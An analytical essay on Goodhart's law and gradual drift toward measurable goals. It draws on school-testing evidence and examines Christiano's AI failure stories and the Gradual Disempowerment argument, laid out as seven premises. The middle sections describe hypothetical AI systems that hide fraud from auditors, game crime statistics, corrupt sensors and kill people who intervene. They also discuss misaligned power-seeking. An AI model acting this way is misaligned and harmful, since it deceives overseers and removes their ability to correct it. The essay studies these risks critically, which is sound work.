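# Correcting measurable failures versus drifting toward what can be measured

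## Proxies, corrections and drift

People who run large organizations, such as a school district, a central bank or a company that deploys AI systems, can rarely observe directly whether the organization is doing what they want. They rely on numbers and reports, and when these show a problem, they fix it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, disagree about how far anyone can rely on such fixes. Some expect them to keep AI useful and under human direction. Others, following an argument popularized by the researcher Paul Christiano, expect them to remove only the failures that someone can see. The disagreement involves a few ideas that are older than modern AI and easier to understand through the example of a school.

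A measure is an observation or statistic that decision-makers can obtain in time to act on it. A June exam result is a measure because a school can use it to change the September timetable. Parents may care whether a pupil will read for pleasure at forty, but that isn't a measure because the answer comes too late for the school to use. A proxy is a measure that people pursue in place of the good it stands for, as when a district tries to raise test scores because it wants children to learn. Optimization means searching many options for the one that scores best on a target. Even a simple method counts, such as keeping the reading programmes that produced the highest scores and dropping the rest.

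Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link to the good it tracked once it becomes a target. The name comes from British monetary policy. After the UK authorities changed how they managed money and credit in 1971, a relationship between money, incomes and interest rates that had looked stable broke down soon after policy came to depend on it. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". His original claim, quoted in full in Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, was that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law, that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be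 to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's version therefore also covers damage to the process being measured, such as schooling, as well as to the measure, such as a test score.

Most people know Goodhart's law in a third wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and her paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997). Davies, in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, objects that this can't be right as it stands, since Goodhart himself advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, and aiming to cut smallpox cases through vaccination doesn't make the case count a worse measure. Davies thinks the law applies only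 to proxies, and that "teaching to the test" is a misnomer for "not testing the right thing". A reader replied under the post that officials count only the smallpox cases that are detected and reported, and could lower that figure by testing less. The reply has some force. Nearly every figure is a proxy to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how closely a figure tracks what it is meant to measure than whether it is a proxy.

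### A school system judged by test scores

New York State requires high school pupils to pass the Regents Examinations to graduate, and for a long time teachers in a pupil's own school marked the papers. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) found suspicious jumps right at the pass marks in scores from New York City's public schools. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated about 6 percent of exams in core subjects, and more than 40 percent of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, the study grew out of work by Wall Street Journal reporters, who had used the state's Freedom of Information Law to get nearly a decade of scores. In 2011 the state's Board of Regents ordered schools to end their longstanding practice of re-scoring papers just below a pass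 mark, and inflation fell by about 80 percent. In 2012 the board gave the marking to teachers from other schools, and the remaining inflation disappeared.

A visible failure is a bad outcome that an existing measure, report or observer reveals. A correction is a change to a proxy, rule or system in response to such a failure. The Regents episode contains both. The correction fully repaired the scores, but its effects on pupils were mixed. Dee and colleagues estimate that a pupil whose score a teacher had raised above the passing mark became 21.9 percentage points more likely to graduate but 11 points less likely to meet the requirements for the more advanced diploma, perhaps because nobody made that pupil relearn the basics. They also think teachers mainly wanted to help their pupils. Score inflation was nearly the same before the school-rating systems of the 2000s as after them.

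Drilling on old papers was harder to identify. Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards* describes an analysis that the Harvard professor Daniel Koretz led for the state, comparing New York's eighth-grade maths test with a national exam. In 2007, 36 percent of pupils nationally would have failed to reach New York's "proficient" level. By 2009 only 19 percent would have, although national scores had barely changed. Koretz mainly suspected coaching on predictable material, which was easier because state law required New York to publish its test questions. A technical error in matching one year's test to the next was also possible, and he could not yet say for certain which was to blame. The state asked its test company for tests that covered more material and were less repetitive.

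Manheim lists repairs of this type: keep the metric secret, randomize it, use several metrics, or choose the metric after the fact. Most have drawbacks. For example, secret test questions are harder to drill students on, but teachers and parents also have less reason to trust a test they can't inspect.

Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, blames score inflation on lax test security rather than high stakes. The Regents case fits that view rather well, since inflation ended when the marking moved, even though the exams mattered as much as ever. If all proxies failed this way, correction would probably be enough.

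In the same years, American schools were also dividing school time differently, a shift that no change to marking or question papers could correct. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 held them accountable mainly for reading and maths. Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reported on a nationally representative survey of 349 districts. Since the law took effect, 44 percent of districts had added time for English or maths while cutting it elsewhere. The minutes below are averages for the districts that reported a change.

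| Subject or period | Share of all districts | Minutes a week before | Minutes a week in 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% added time | 378 | 520 |
| Maths | 45% added time | 264 | 352 |
| Social studies | 36% cut time | 239 | 164 |
| Science | 28% cut time | 226 | 152 |
| Recess | 20% cut time | 184 | 144 |
| Art and music | 16% cut time | 154 | 100 |
| Physical education | 9% cut time | 115 | 75 |

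New York used to test social studies in grades 5 and 8. Pupils did badly, and Chalkbeat's *The end of the state Social Studies test is condemned in a study* (2011) quotes school officials explaining that they paid little attention to the results because the tests were "not among the criteria" for judging schools. In June 2010 the Board of Regents dropped both tests, one of several measures that the New York State Education Department described as deficit-reducing.

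Eckers (2020), in *The Impact of Eliminating the New York State Elementary Social Studies Assessment*, compared a cohort that had to take the test in 2009 with one assessed eight years later, after the state had abolished it. The later cohort scored 11 percent lower overall and 21 percent lower on United States and New York history. On the written questions, the drop was about twice as large for pupils in special education as for the rest. The study covers two cohorts in one affluent district, and other things changed in those eight years, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The direction is plausible but slightly surprising, because officials said they mostly ignored the test. It may still have helped keep some teaching going. The loss came to light because a researcher assessed children in a subject that the state had stopped testing.

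Drift is a gradual shift of effort and outcomes toward what people measure and away from what they don't. Social studies is the mild case, because anyone who wants to measure it can write a test. Curiosity is a harder case. Manheim lists it, along with life satisfaction and informed citizenship, among the aims of education that are hard to measure because they are long-term. It is a hard-to-measure good, meaning something people value but whose presence or loss they can't reliably detect when they make the decision. It is an open question whether test-driven schooling has made children less curious. If it has, the loss wouldn't lower any school's results, and there would be no figures for reporters to request or school boards to discuss.

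### Telling the failures apart

Some proxies are inaccurate from the start, and others stop tracking the goal when people optimize for them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, and the simplest is always present. A test score can be written as *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is what the pupil knows and the noise is luck. A district that selects its highest scorers therefore selects for both knowledge and luck. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and the variance of luck is a quarter that of knowledge, then a pupil who scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 16 points above average in knowledge. For a pupil who scores 40 points above average, the gap grows from 4 points to 8. This is disappointing but fairly harmless, since higher scorers still know more on average.

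Their other mechanisms can have worse effects. A relationship between the measure and the goal that held over the ordinary range may fail at the extremes. The person in charge may change something that raises the score without advancing the goal, like a teacher who trains general exam technique. People with different aims may also exploit the measure, as in the (possibly legendary) story from colonial India of residents who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

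How readily a proxy can be corrected depends a good deal on the kind of fault it has. Pressure on New York's state maths test opened a gap between its results and those of the national test, and an analyst could find the gap because both tests measured the same thing. A school rating based on reading and maths omits history from the start, even if nobody games it, and no discrepancy within the rating will reveal the omission.

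It also matters whether people missed a failure or saw it and did nothing. By 2008, the Center on Education Policy had published the minutes of teaching time that showed much of the narrowing in American schools. England offers a longer case. In 2010 its government introduced the EBacc, which rated schools on whether pupils took English, maths, science, a humanities subject and a language in their exams at sixteen. The Independent reported that a later review concluded the measure had "to some degree unnecessarily constrained students’ choices" and limited the time available for arts and vocational subjects. Ministers then announced its removal in *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*, conceding that it had also failed to get more pupils to take languages.

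By 30 November 2026, the government had published a new draft curriculum, along with plans for further changes to secondary league tables and for making a primary grammar test optional (Schools Week, *Curriculum and assessment reforms*, 2026). Arts education leaders welcomed the overhaul after years of campaigning, according to Ware's *Arts education leaders welcome overhaul of England’s school curriculum* (2026). So a society can notice a drift and act on it, though here it took about sixteen years. It probably helped that art has teachers, who could see what was happening to their subject.

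Drift differs from sudden breakdown mostly in having no moment at which anyone would object. The 2009 cheating scandal in Atlanta's schools ended with administrators in jail. By contrast, the American districts that cut social studies removed 76 minutes a week over about five years. Spread evenly, that is another three minutes a day each year, which is probably too small a change for parents to protest.

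In *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*, Manheim (2016) argues that organizations with vague goals drift toward whatever is easy to count, and gives a small example from personal experience. Adding a screenshot of a good quotation to a tweet raised "engagement". Nobody had cheated and every step had looked like an improvement, but a closer look at the statistics showed that people were clicking on the picture and skipping the article.

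### Why quick scores suit machine learning

Machine learning is a very thorough form of optimization. A model is, roughly, a huge set of adjustable numbers. In a common form of training, the model produces an output, and a program scores it and shifts each number slightly in the direction that should raise the score. This repeats, often millions of times. A single machine can run 86,400 rounds in a day if each score takes one second, but a researcher gets perhaps two rounds in a career if each score takes twenty years.

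Fast feedback also makes it fairly clear which choice produced a result, whereas an adult's love of learning may come partly from any of ten thousand lessons, or from none of them. Frequent scoring reduces the effect of luck, since averaging 10,000 independent scores makes the random error a hundred times smaller. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that goes in the same direction every time, so if a test leaves out history, the average of 10,000 scores still won't show how well students know it.

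The developers of a tutoring program that learns from its pupils' results could train it on next week's quiz and have a much better program by the end of term. To train it to foster curiosity that lasts to age thirty, they would need another proxy, some early sign such as the number of questions a child asks. The program might still make children more curious, since good teaching often does several things at once, but nothing in the training would show whether it had. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that Goodhart effects matter more as more optimization power goes into the proxy, which is why they regard the problem as especially critical for AI.

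The developers would keep fixing the program. They would catch it leaking answers, then catch it drilling pupils, and after each fix the quiz results would be a better guide to what pupils knew of the quizzed material. Repeated correction might bring outcomes closer to what people want, or only closer to what they can check. The hopeful possibility is that neglecting something people value eventually causes a visible failure, which someone then repairs, as seems to be happening with the arts in England. The other possibility is that each repair makes the checked part more trustworthy, so people rely on it more, and less and less keeps whatever is unchecked from drifting.

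## The argument and its premises

The best-known version of the pessimistic view comes from *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers publish. It describes a future in which people get richer for a while and fix problems as they find them, but human intentions gradually stop deciding where society goes. Christiano contrasts this with the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise.

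Christiano's main example is a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, because Bob reacts quickly. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder. No quick result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Christiano thinks machine learning will widen this gap, since it can try far more messages than any campaign office. He lists similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime.

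Christiano expects institutions to use this power by giving AI systems proxies to pursue, and the proxies to diverge from the goals they stand for. Companies that pursue profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces that try to reduce complaints end up suppressing them. For a while, people correct these problems by improving the proxies and forbidding the worst abuses. But as the system grows more complex, correcting it becomes too hard for human reasoning and "requires its own trial and error", which again needs an easily measured target.

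That last step is the least obvious. Donald Hobson, commenting under *What failure looks like*, imagined a system told to lower the crime rate. It makes the crime report form longer, so fewer people report crimes. Humans soon notice and stop it. Hobson thought humans would have to patch many such failures before a system found a method that nobody noticed. He found this fairly reassuring, because a string of public failures would make people slow to trust the system.

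Suppose a city runs thousands of these systems and nobody understands them all. A police chief who knows why a longer form lowers the figures can shorten the form. Without knowing why the figures moved, the chief can only try various repairs and keep the ones after which scandals became rarer. A repair that hides scandals will pass that test as easily as one that removes their causes. New York's Board of Regents didn't have this problem with its exams because it could see why teachers shouldn't mark their own pupils' papers, so it had other people mark them.

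Christiano doubts that people would ever agree that things had gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense it, and there might be populist pushes for reform, though most would be poorly directed. Educated people would sincerely disagree, because the forces taking control away from people would look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that slowed the process would fall behind economically and militarily.

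### A story in which the repairs work

Two years later, Christiano developed the idea as fiction in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). "Outer" alignment is the problem of giving an AI system a training target that captures what people want, as opposed to getting the system to pursue that target. He made alignment harder and society more competent than he expects, and guessed that the story sits at the 10th to 20th percentile on such counts. The story is a useful test of correction because the people in it are good at correcting problems, though these assumptions mean it isn't a forecast.

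At first, AI systems run factories, design drones and choose investments in ways that people understand. As the pace increases, people can no longer tell why one robot design is better than another, or assess an investment case that relies on strange forecasts of electricity prices. They begin to judge by results. Shares pay out, products sell, bank balances rise, and American cities stay safe in elaborate war games.

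Judging by results goes wrong in three ways early on, and people have a sensible repair for each.

| What people saw | What had happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A rising investment balance | The AI adviser had bought into a Ponzi scheme | Penalize the adviser heavily if the investment later turns out to be a fraud |
| An excellent quarterly report from a factory | The factory had colluded with its auditors, and the revenue didn't exist | Train on the corrected figures and add a large penalty |
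| Good news from a city in a war game | The defending drones had let the enemy in and corrupted the city's communications | Check satellites and other indicators too |

These repairs make the systems behave better. But an adviser that loses reward whenever a fraud is discovered has a reason to hide fraud as well as to avoid it. In Christiano's words, the real goal of these systems now "includes making sure that nothing looks fishy next year". For a long time, honest work is the easiest way to achieve that, because tampering with one camera doesn't help when a hundred others show the same scene.

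So people add more checks. They audit the auditors, and they keep recordings of the auditors' offices and email in case anyone threatens the auditors. When untraceable drones could make theft and kidnapping easy, governments bring in rules that make someone liable for each attack. AI systems build and run the surveillance and bookkeeping behind those rules. The cities are safe, though no human really understands how the arrangement works. Governments likewise know that their treaties work because nobody is dying.

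The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. An inspector who takes one apart finds huge numbers of incomprehensible machines and has to ask another AI system whether the factory makes widgets or weapons. Years of training to ensure that nothing ever causes trouble have shaped that system's judgement too. The inspector learns nothing from the AI auditors, because some always report that all is well, and others, which people have trained to be sceptical, always report a danger that they can't demonstrate in terms a human would follow.

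By this stage people can see the world only through the systems they are trying to check. Eventually machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, replace the training data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and none of this appears in any report. If the catastrophe were going to be visible on camera, the forecasts would have shown it and people would have prevented it.

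The story's ending depends on the claim that new kinds of measurement have to come from people, who Christiano thinks are far too slow to keep up. Automated systems can build more sensors, but only by optimizing some metric that people already have. To see something new, a person has to think of a problem in advance or tell a real warning from a bogus one. Whether people can keep up depends on the pace of change. The story takes about three years to get from a somewhat strange world to explosive growth, while Christiano's own guess ranges from three years to thirty. He says a much slower version would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. The story also leaves out the large amount of alignment research, much of it by AI systems, that he expects in such a world. This is quite a big omission, although he thinks there is a reasonable chance that the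 research wouldn't succeed.

### Why institutions have needed people

Governments and companies have always worked from crude measures, and many of them have still served people tolerably well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) attribute this to institutions' need for people. People influence institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

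Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for more than a century. Firms therefore have to hire people and sell to them. If AI does the work, most households lose their main income and firms have less reason to care what those households want, even though GDP could be growing quickly.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas and customs spread through people, and a custom that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. This safeguard weakens once AI systems can create and pass on culture themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about the speed of cultural change, since societies have usually taken decades to develop resistance to threats like spam and online radicalization.

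States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. The paper's example of a state with a weaker need for its citizens is the rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue and can give them less attention. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police and administration might be in a similar position.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep another in check only moves the burden. If a government taxed AI profits and shared out the money, for instance, citizens would depend on the state for their income when it no longer depended on them for revenue.

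This matters for drift because an institution that needs people is harmed when it neglects them, whether or not it measures the neglect. A country whose schools teach only what the exams cover will eventually run short of capable workers, however good the exam results are. If AI systems can do those workers' jobs, the shortage never comes, and the country loses a warning that didn't depend on any statistic.

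To make up for such losses, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether humans can follow it. These statistics would be worth having, but they are also proxies. A legislature could write shorter laws and still leave their interpretation to machines. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against.

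### Seven premises

Clarke, in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, condensed Christiano's 2019 post into five steps, and Kulveit and colleagues list six claims of their own. The combined argument needs seven premises:

1. Some important goods are hard to measure.
2. AI strengthens the pursuit of measured goals more than the pursuit of unmeasured ones.
3. People correct only visible failures.
4. Measurement does not catch up.
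5. Unmeasured losses do not register in time by other routes.
6. Competition punishes those who hold back.
7. People cannot undo the result.

If all seven hold, a society can repair every failure it sees and still end up permanently worse off.

All three texts more or less assume premise 1, that some important goods are hard to measure. Christiano gives examples of such goods but doesn't say what makes them hard to measure. Jan Kulveit himself questioned the premise in a 2019 comment under Christiano's post. He suggested that human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and a rich model of the world, in which case good enough proxies could represent them. He added that he didn't know whether this was true, and that the match between proxies and values might not survive further scaling.

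The 2019 post is mainly a case for premise 2, that AI favours measured goals. Kulveit and colleagues claim more narrowly that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively.

Premise 3, that people correct only visible failures, is too strong as stated, because people also act on forecasts. In the 2021 story, they tackle the drone problem before it becomes really terrifying. The premise is more believable if a convincing forecast counts as seeing a failure. But then good forecasting counts as measurement, and the argument depends more on premise 4, that measurement doesn't catch up. Christiano defends premise 4 at length in the 2021 story but in only a sentence or two in the 2019 post. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to the 2019 post that AI would plausibly improve human reasoning too, so he somewhat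 expected the problem to be solved by default.

Kulveit and colleagues contribute most to premise 5, that unmeasured losses don't register by other routes, since they explain why one such route has worked and why it might stop working. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, describes a route that might keep working. It predicts that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while others flourish and attract imitators. This seems plausible for harms like addiction to videos, where friends and family can see the damage. It's less convincing for a loss that everyone suffers at once, because there is nobody better off to copy.

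Christiano relies on premise 6, that those who hold back lose out to competitors, but argues for it only briefly. In the 2021 story, AI systems show people good forecasts of what would happen if America stopped and China didn't. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the premise more fully, and apply it both to states and to companies that keep strict human oversight. The 2025 notes object that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that their leaders would have very strong reasons to avoid losing power by competing and, if alignment goes well, truthful AI advice. According to the notes, a small group of humans is much more likely to end up with most of the power than everyone is to lose it.

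Premise 7, that people can't undo the result, has the least support. Clarke complained that the 2019 post doesn't explain why people couldn't stop the trend before it was too late, and proposed five mechanisms to fill the gap. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought partial alignment would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI. Christiano himself later wrote that misaligned power-seeking, meaning AI systems gathering power against human wishes, is "the main way the problem is locked in". This concedes that chasing measures, though it causes the problem, is not the main thing that makes it permanent. Kulveit and colleagues disagree, because they think people could lose their leverage, including strikes and the threat of revolt, without any AI system setting out to take it.

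The argument fails in different ways depending on which premise is false. If every important good can be measured well enough, or if AI helps people pursue unmeasured goods just as much, then AI adds nothing special to an old problem. If people eventually learn to measure the neglected goods, or notice the neglect in some other way, the loss becomes visible and the drift lasts only until someone repairs it. The pessimistic conclusion therefore requires that neither happens. If only the last two premises are false, the drift still happens and does harm, but people can slow it down or reverse it, as England is now doing with its school league tables.

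An argument with seven premises is weaker than it sounds when told as a story. A reader who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 21 percent chance, and about 33 percent to the first five premises, which are enough for a drift that people might still reverse. The 80 percent is only an illustration, and a premise may well hold for some goods and fail for others. But 21 percent would still be a very high chance of a permanent loss.

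### Two early objections

In a comment on the 2019 post, Tobias Baumann asked why powerful AI should make any of this worse. Baumann argued that humans also optimize for what is easy to measure, especially in organizations, and usually keep the resulting harm in check to some degree. If current machine learning can't pursue hard-to-measure goals, Baumann saw that as a limitation of current methods, which a system with general intelligence should be able to overcome. Baumann called these perennial issues that might get better or worse with advanced AI.

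Christiano answered that "machine learning" largely refers to a few technologies that either "try a bunch of things and do more of what works" or predict what will work and do that. Both require a way to tell what works. He agreed that AI doesn't have to work this way, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. He added that getting past this problem would, in a real sense, require solving alignment.

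The reply seems right for systems that people build by trial and error, though it doesn't fully answer Baumann. A very capable system might understand what it would mean for Bob to choose wisely, but whether it tries to help him depends on what its training rewarded, and the trainers still have to score something. John Maxwell, another commenter, suggested trying many measurements and seeing which generalizes best. This should help with goods that somebody can eventually check, but for other goods there is nothing to compare the measurements against.

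Christiano is also more hopeful than the two stories suggest. He wrote the 2019 post to describe what happens if people fail to achieve intent alignment, that is, to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. In the comments he said that in his median outcome "people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe", so for him the argument describes one of the less likely futures.

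Kulveit and colleagues are much less reassured by intent alignment, because they think society can drift even while each AI system does what its instructions say. This is probably the main difference between the two versions of the argument. Intent alignment helps unmeasured goods most when the people giving the instructions care about them. If Bob wants to vote wisely, an AI system that is really trying to help him will pursue that goal even though nobody can score it. But a system that is really trying to help a company will pursue a good quarter if that is what the company wants.

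The other objection is historical. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky recalls the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving linear optimization problems. Dantzig carefully collected data to optimize his own diet with it and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. In Grue_Slinky's view, people typically try a new tool on everything, quickly notice where it doesn't work, and stop using it there.

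The mathematics explains why the answers were so absurd. A linear program for a diet chooses an amount of each food to get the best total score within nutritional limits. If a best answer exists, there is always one that uses no more foods than there are limits, so the method tends to choose large amounts of a few foods rather than mix many. When the data make one food look slightly too good, the result can include an enormous quantity of it, such as 500 gallons of vinegar, which anyone can see is wrong.

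This is decent evidence that people reject ridiculous answers, but much weaker evidence that they reject wrong answers that look fine. Suppose the computer had produced a pleasant, varied menu that met every limit on Dantzig's list but lacked some nutrient that scientists hadn't yet identified. He would presumably have eaten it, and any harm might have taken years to appear. Each time he banned an absurd food, he removed an error he could see, and if he had continued until a menu looked reasonable, he would have chosen it for that reason.

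He stopped after a few bad answers made him distrust the method altogether, which supports the optimists. It helped that he knew what dinner normally looks like, so he could judge the menu without asking the computer, and that he lost nothing by going back to ordinary food. But an investor in Christiano's 2021 story has no independent idea of what a sound portfolio looks like, and a general who switched off the automated drones might lose the war.

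## What makes a good hard to measure

The goods in the argument's first premise are hard to measure for different reasons, and the reason determines what kind of remedy could work. This year's statistics include neither a pupil's love of reading at forty nor a burglary that never took place. A researcher who waited could observe the reading, but nobody will ever observe the burglary. Four properties account for most of the difficulty: delay, diffuseness, counterfactuality and contestedness. A good can have more than one.

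### Delay

A good is delayed when its effect comes after someone has judged the decision that produced it. A pension is hard to measure almost entirely because of this delay. Everyone agrees on what it means for a fund to pay its pensioners, and pensioners notice if it doesn't, but the managers who ran the fund badly may have collected their bonuses twenty years earlier.

Waiting solves this problem, though slowly, and waiting once can spare others the wait. If researchers follow one generation of children for thirty years and find an early sign that predicts how they turn out, schools can use that sign with the next generation. Without such research, the early signs are guesses. Manheim points out that schools rely on intermediate results, such as grades, whose relationship to the final goals is often unknown or poorly understood.

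This repair is hard to apply to AI tutoring. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed research on generative AI in education for Stanford University in November 2026. They found some American studies in which students kept their gains until a follow-up test three days to a week later, but concluded that the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term gains. A ten-year-old who uses an AI tutor in 2026 will turn thirty in 2046. Waiting until then would give a sound answer about a product that presumably nobody will still be using. Waiting works better for things that stay much the same for decades, such as cigarettes, than for things that developers replace every few months.

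### Diffuseness

A good is diffuse when each person's share of it is too small to notice, even if the whole effect is already present. Suppose a homework app lowers every pupil's maths score by a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. No parent could see that in one child, whose marks vary far more from week to week.

In this case, the solution is to pool data from many pupils so that luck averages out. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a study needs roughly 16/*d*² pupils in each of two groups. For an effect of a fiftieth of a standard deviation, it needs about 40,000 pupils with the app and 40,000 without it. A single school can't collect that much data, but a ministry or the app's owner could.

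Walker and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Rismanchian and others that used a maths platform's records to look for a loss of this kind. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems written as text, which they could easily enter into a chatbot, than on problems built around graphs. They also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems on supervised tests. Students may have been skipping some of the thinking. A teacher watching one student hurry through a page of word problems would have had little reason to suspect this.

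Pooling adds up what is in each person's record, so it can miss a good that consists in the differences between records. American law schools had different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving a poor local community, before the magazine US News & World Report began to rank them. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) reports that, according to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, most schools have since abandoned those missions to do well in the rankings. Each applicant lost a few options that they might not have chosen anyway. Average salaries and exam results could stay the same while the schools became more alike. Anyone could discover this by comparing the schools' missions, but only if they thought to do so.

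### Counterfactuality

A good is counterfactual when it consists in something not happening. When police prevent a burglary, the house looks like any other that wasn't burgled. Waiting doesn't help, because the burglary won't happen later either. Pooling records from a million such houses doesn't help, because the records don't show which ones a burglar would otherwise have entered.

Most claims that something helped are partly counterfactual, because they mean that things went better than they would have otherwise. For a pupil *i* with an AI tutor, the benefit is *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0), where *Y*ᵢ(1) is the pupil's score with the tutor and *Y*ᵢ(0) is the score the same pupil would have got without it. Nobody can observe both scores. But if researchers assign the tutor at random, the pupils with and without it otherwise differ only by chance. The difference between the two groups' average scores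 is then a fair estimate of the average benefit, though it doesn't show which pupils benefited.

Good experiments of this type are scarce. The collection that Walker and colleagues drew on held 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026, and only 52 of them, about 3 percent, met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. That figure slightly understates the quality of the research, because many of the papers were descriptive studies or reviews not designed to test causes. Of the 868 newer papers, 201 were randomized trials or quasi-experiments, which compare groups that researchers didn't assign at random, but only 32 met the standard. An AI model did the first round of screening and may have wrongly rejected a few good studies.

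School leaders might not notice the shortage of strong evidence, because there is plenty of weaker evidence. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that each combined the results of earlier research on AI in education. All 39 had reached positive conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. By contrast, Walker and colleagues found that students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce their work, but that neither use helped consistently.

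Experiments also need a comparison group, and some goods don't allow one. Nuclear weapons may have prevented a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but nobody can confirm this because there is no second Cold War without them to compare. AI in schools may become a milder case. Researchers can give an AI tutor to half the classes in a district, but they can't raise half of a country's children in an economy without AI.

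### Contestedness

A good is contested when people disagree about what would count as having it. W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some concepts, including art and democracy, give rise to endless but reasonable disputes. He imagined a sport in which the champions are the team that plays best, with no agreed score to decide which team that is. One team might be known for its speed and another for its strategy, and each team's supporters insist that its style is the right way to play. They can disagree about this even when they agree on everything that happened in the matches. Concepts like this express approval and have several parts that people weigh differently.

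More data won't settle such a dispute. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova describes three ways psychologists measure well-being: the balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, people's own judgement of how their life is going, and flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and meaning. Each rules out some findings in advance. Someone who complains constantly can't count as doing well on a survey of life satisfaction, nor can a tortured artist on a measure of pleasant emotions, however strongly the artist endorses that life.

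A disagreement about values can be hard to distinguish from a measurement error. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that a higher income improved people's evaluation of their lives but, beyond a certain point, not their emotional well-being. Economic growth could therefore look good or nearly useless depending on the measure. In 2023 Kahneman and two colleagues concluded that the 2010 questions could not distinguish degrees of happiness among fairly happy people, and that most people's happiness keeps rising with income. Part of the apparent conflict between two ideas of well-being therefore came from poorly designed survey questions.

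Where the conflict is real, someone has to make a value judgement. Alexandrova wants researchers to state the value judgements behind their measures and then check whether a result holds on every major view of well-being. This check may settle many cases. For example, good measures of child well-being cover conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, which would count as good on most views. If the views still conflict, she would put the choice to a public discussion that includes the people whose well-being is at stake. Britain's Office for National Statistics did something similar between 2010 and 2012, and included as many items in its measure as was practical. This gave the measure some legitimacy, but a government can't work out from a long list how much health to give up for more education.

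Researchers can also make the decision without noticing. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova complains that researchers mostly test well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour. Such tests can show that two questionnaires agree, but not that either measures well-being.

### Christiano's pairs

In his 2019 post, Christiano lists five pairs of goals, one easy to measure and one hard. The four properties show that the hard goals are difficult to measure in different ways and to different degrees.

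| Easy to measure | Hard to measure | Main difficulty | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true | All four, for political questions | Trials on questions with known answers |
| Reducing a feeling of uncertainty | Increasing knowledge | Delay | A later test without help |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life | Contestedness and delay | A decision about what a good life includes |
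| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime | Counterfactuality | Assigning patrols to districts at random |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing control over resources | Counterfactuality | Trying to spend some of it |

Gains in knowledge are easier to measure than their place on the list suggests. Walker and colleagues cite studies in which undergraduates liked working with AI or found the work lighter but learned no more. In one Brazilian study, students with AI finished a presentation faster but then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. A surprise test is an easy way to check whether people know as much as they think they do, at least in the short term.

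Wealth is also harder to test than it looks. An investor's control over resources depends on what would happen if they, or every investor at once, tried to withdraw everything, and few people want to try that. A small withdrawal is easier to try, but it can't rule out a Ponzi scheme, which pays small withdrawals promptly.

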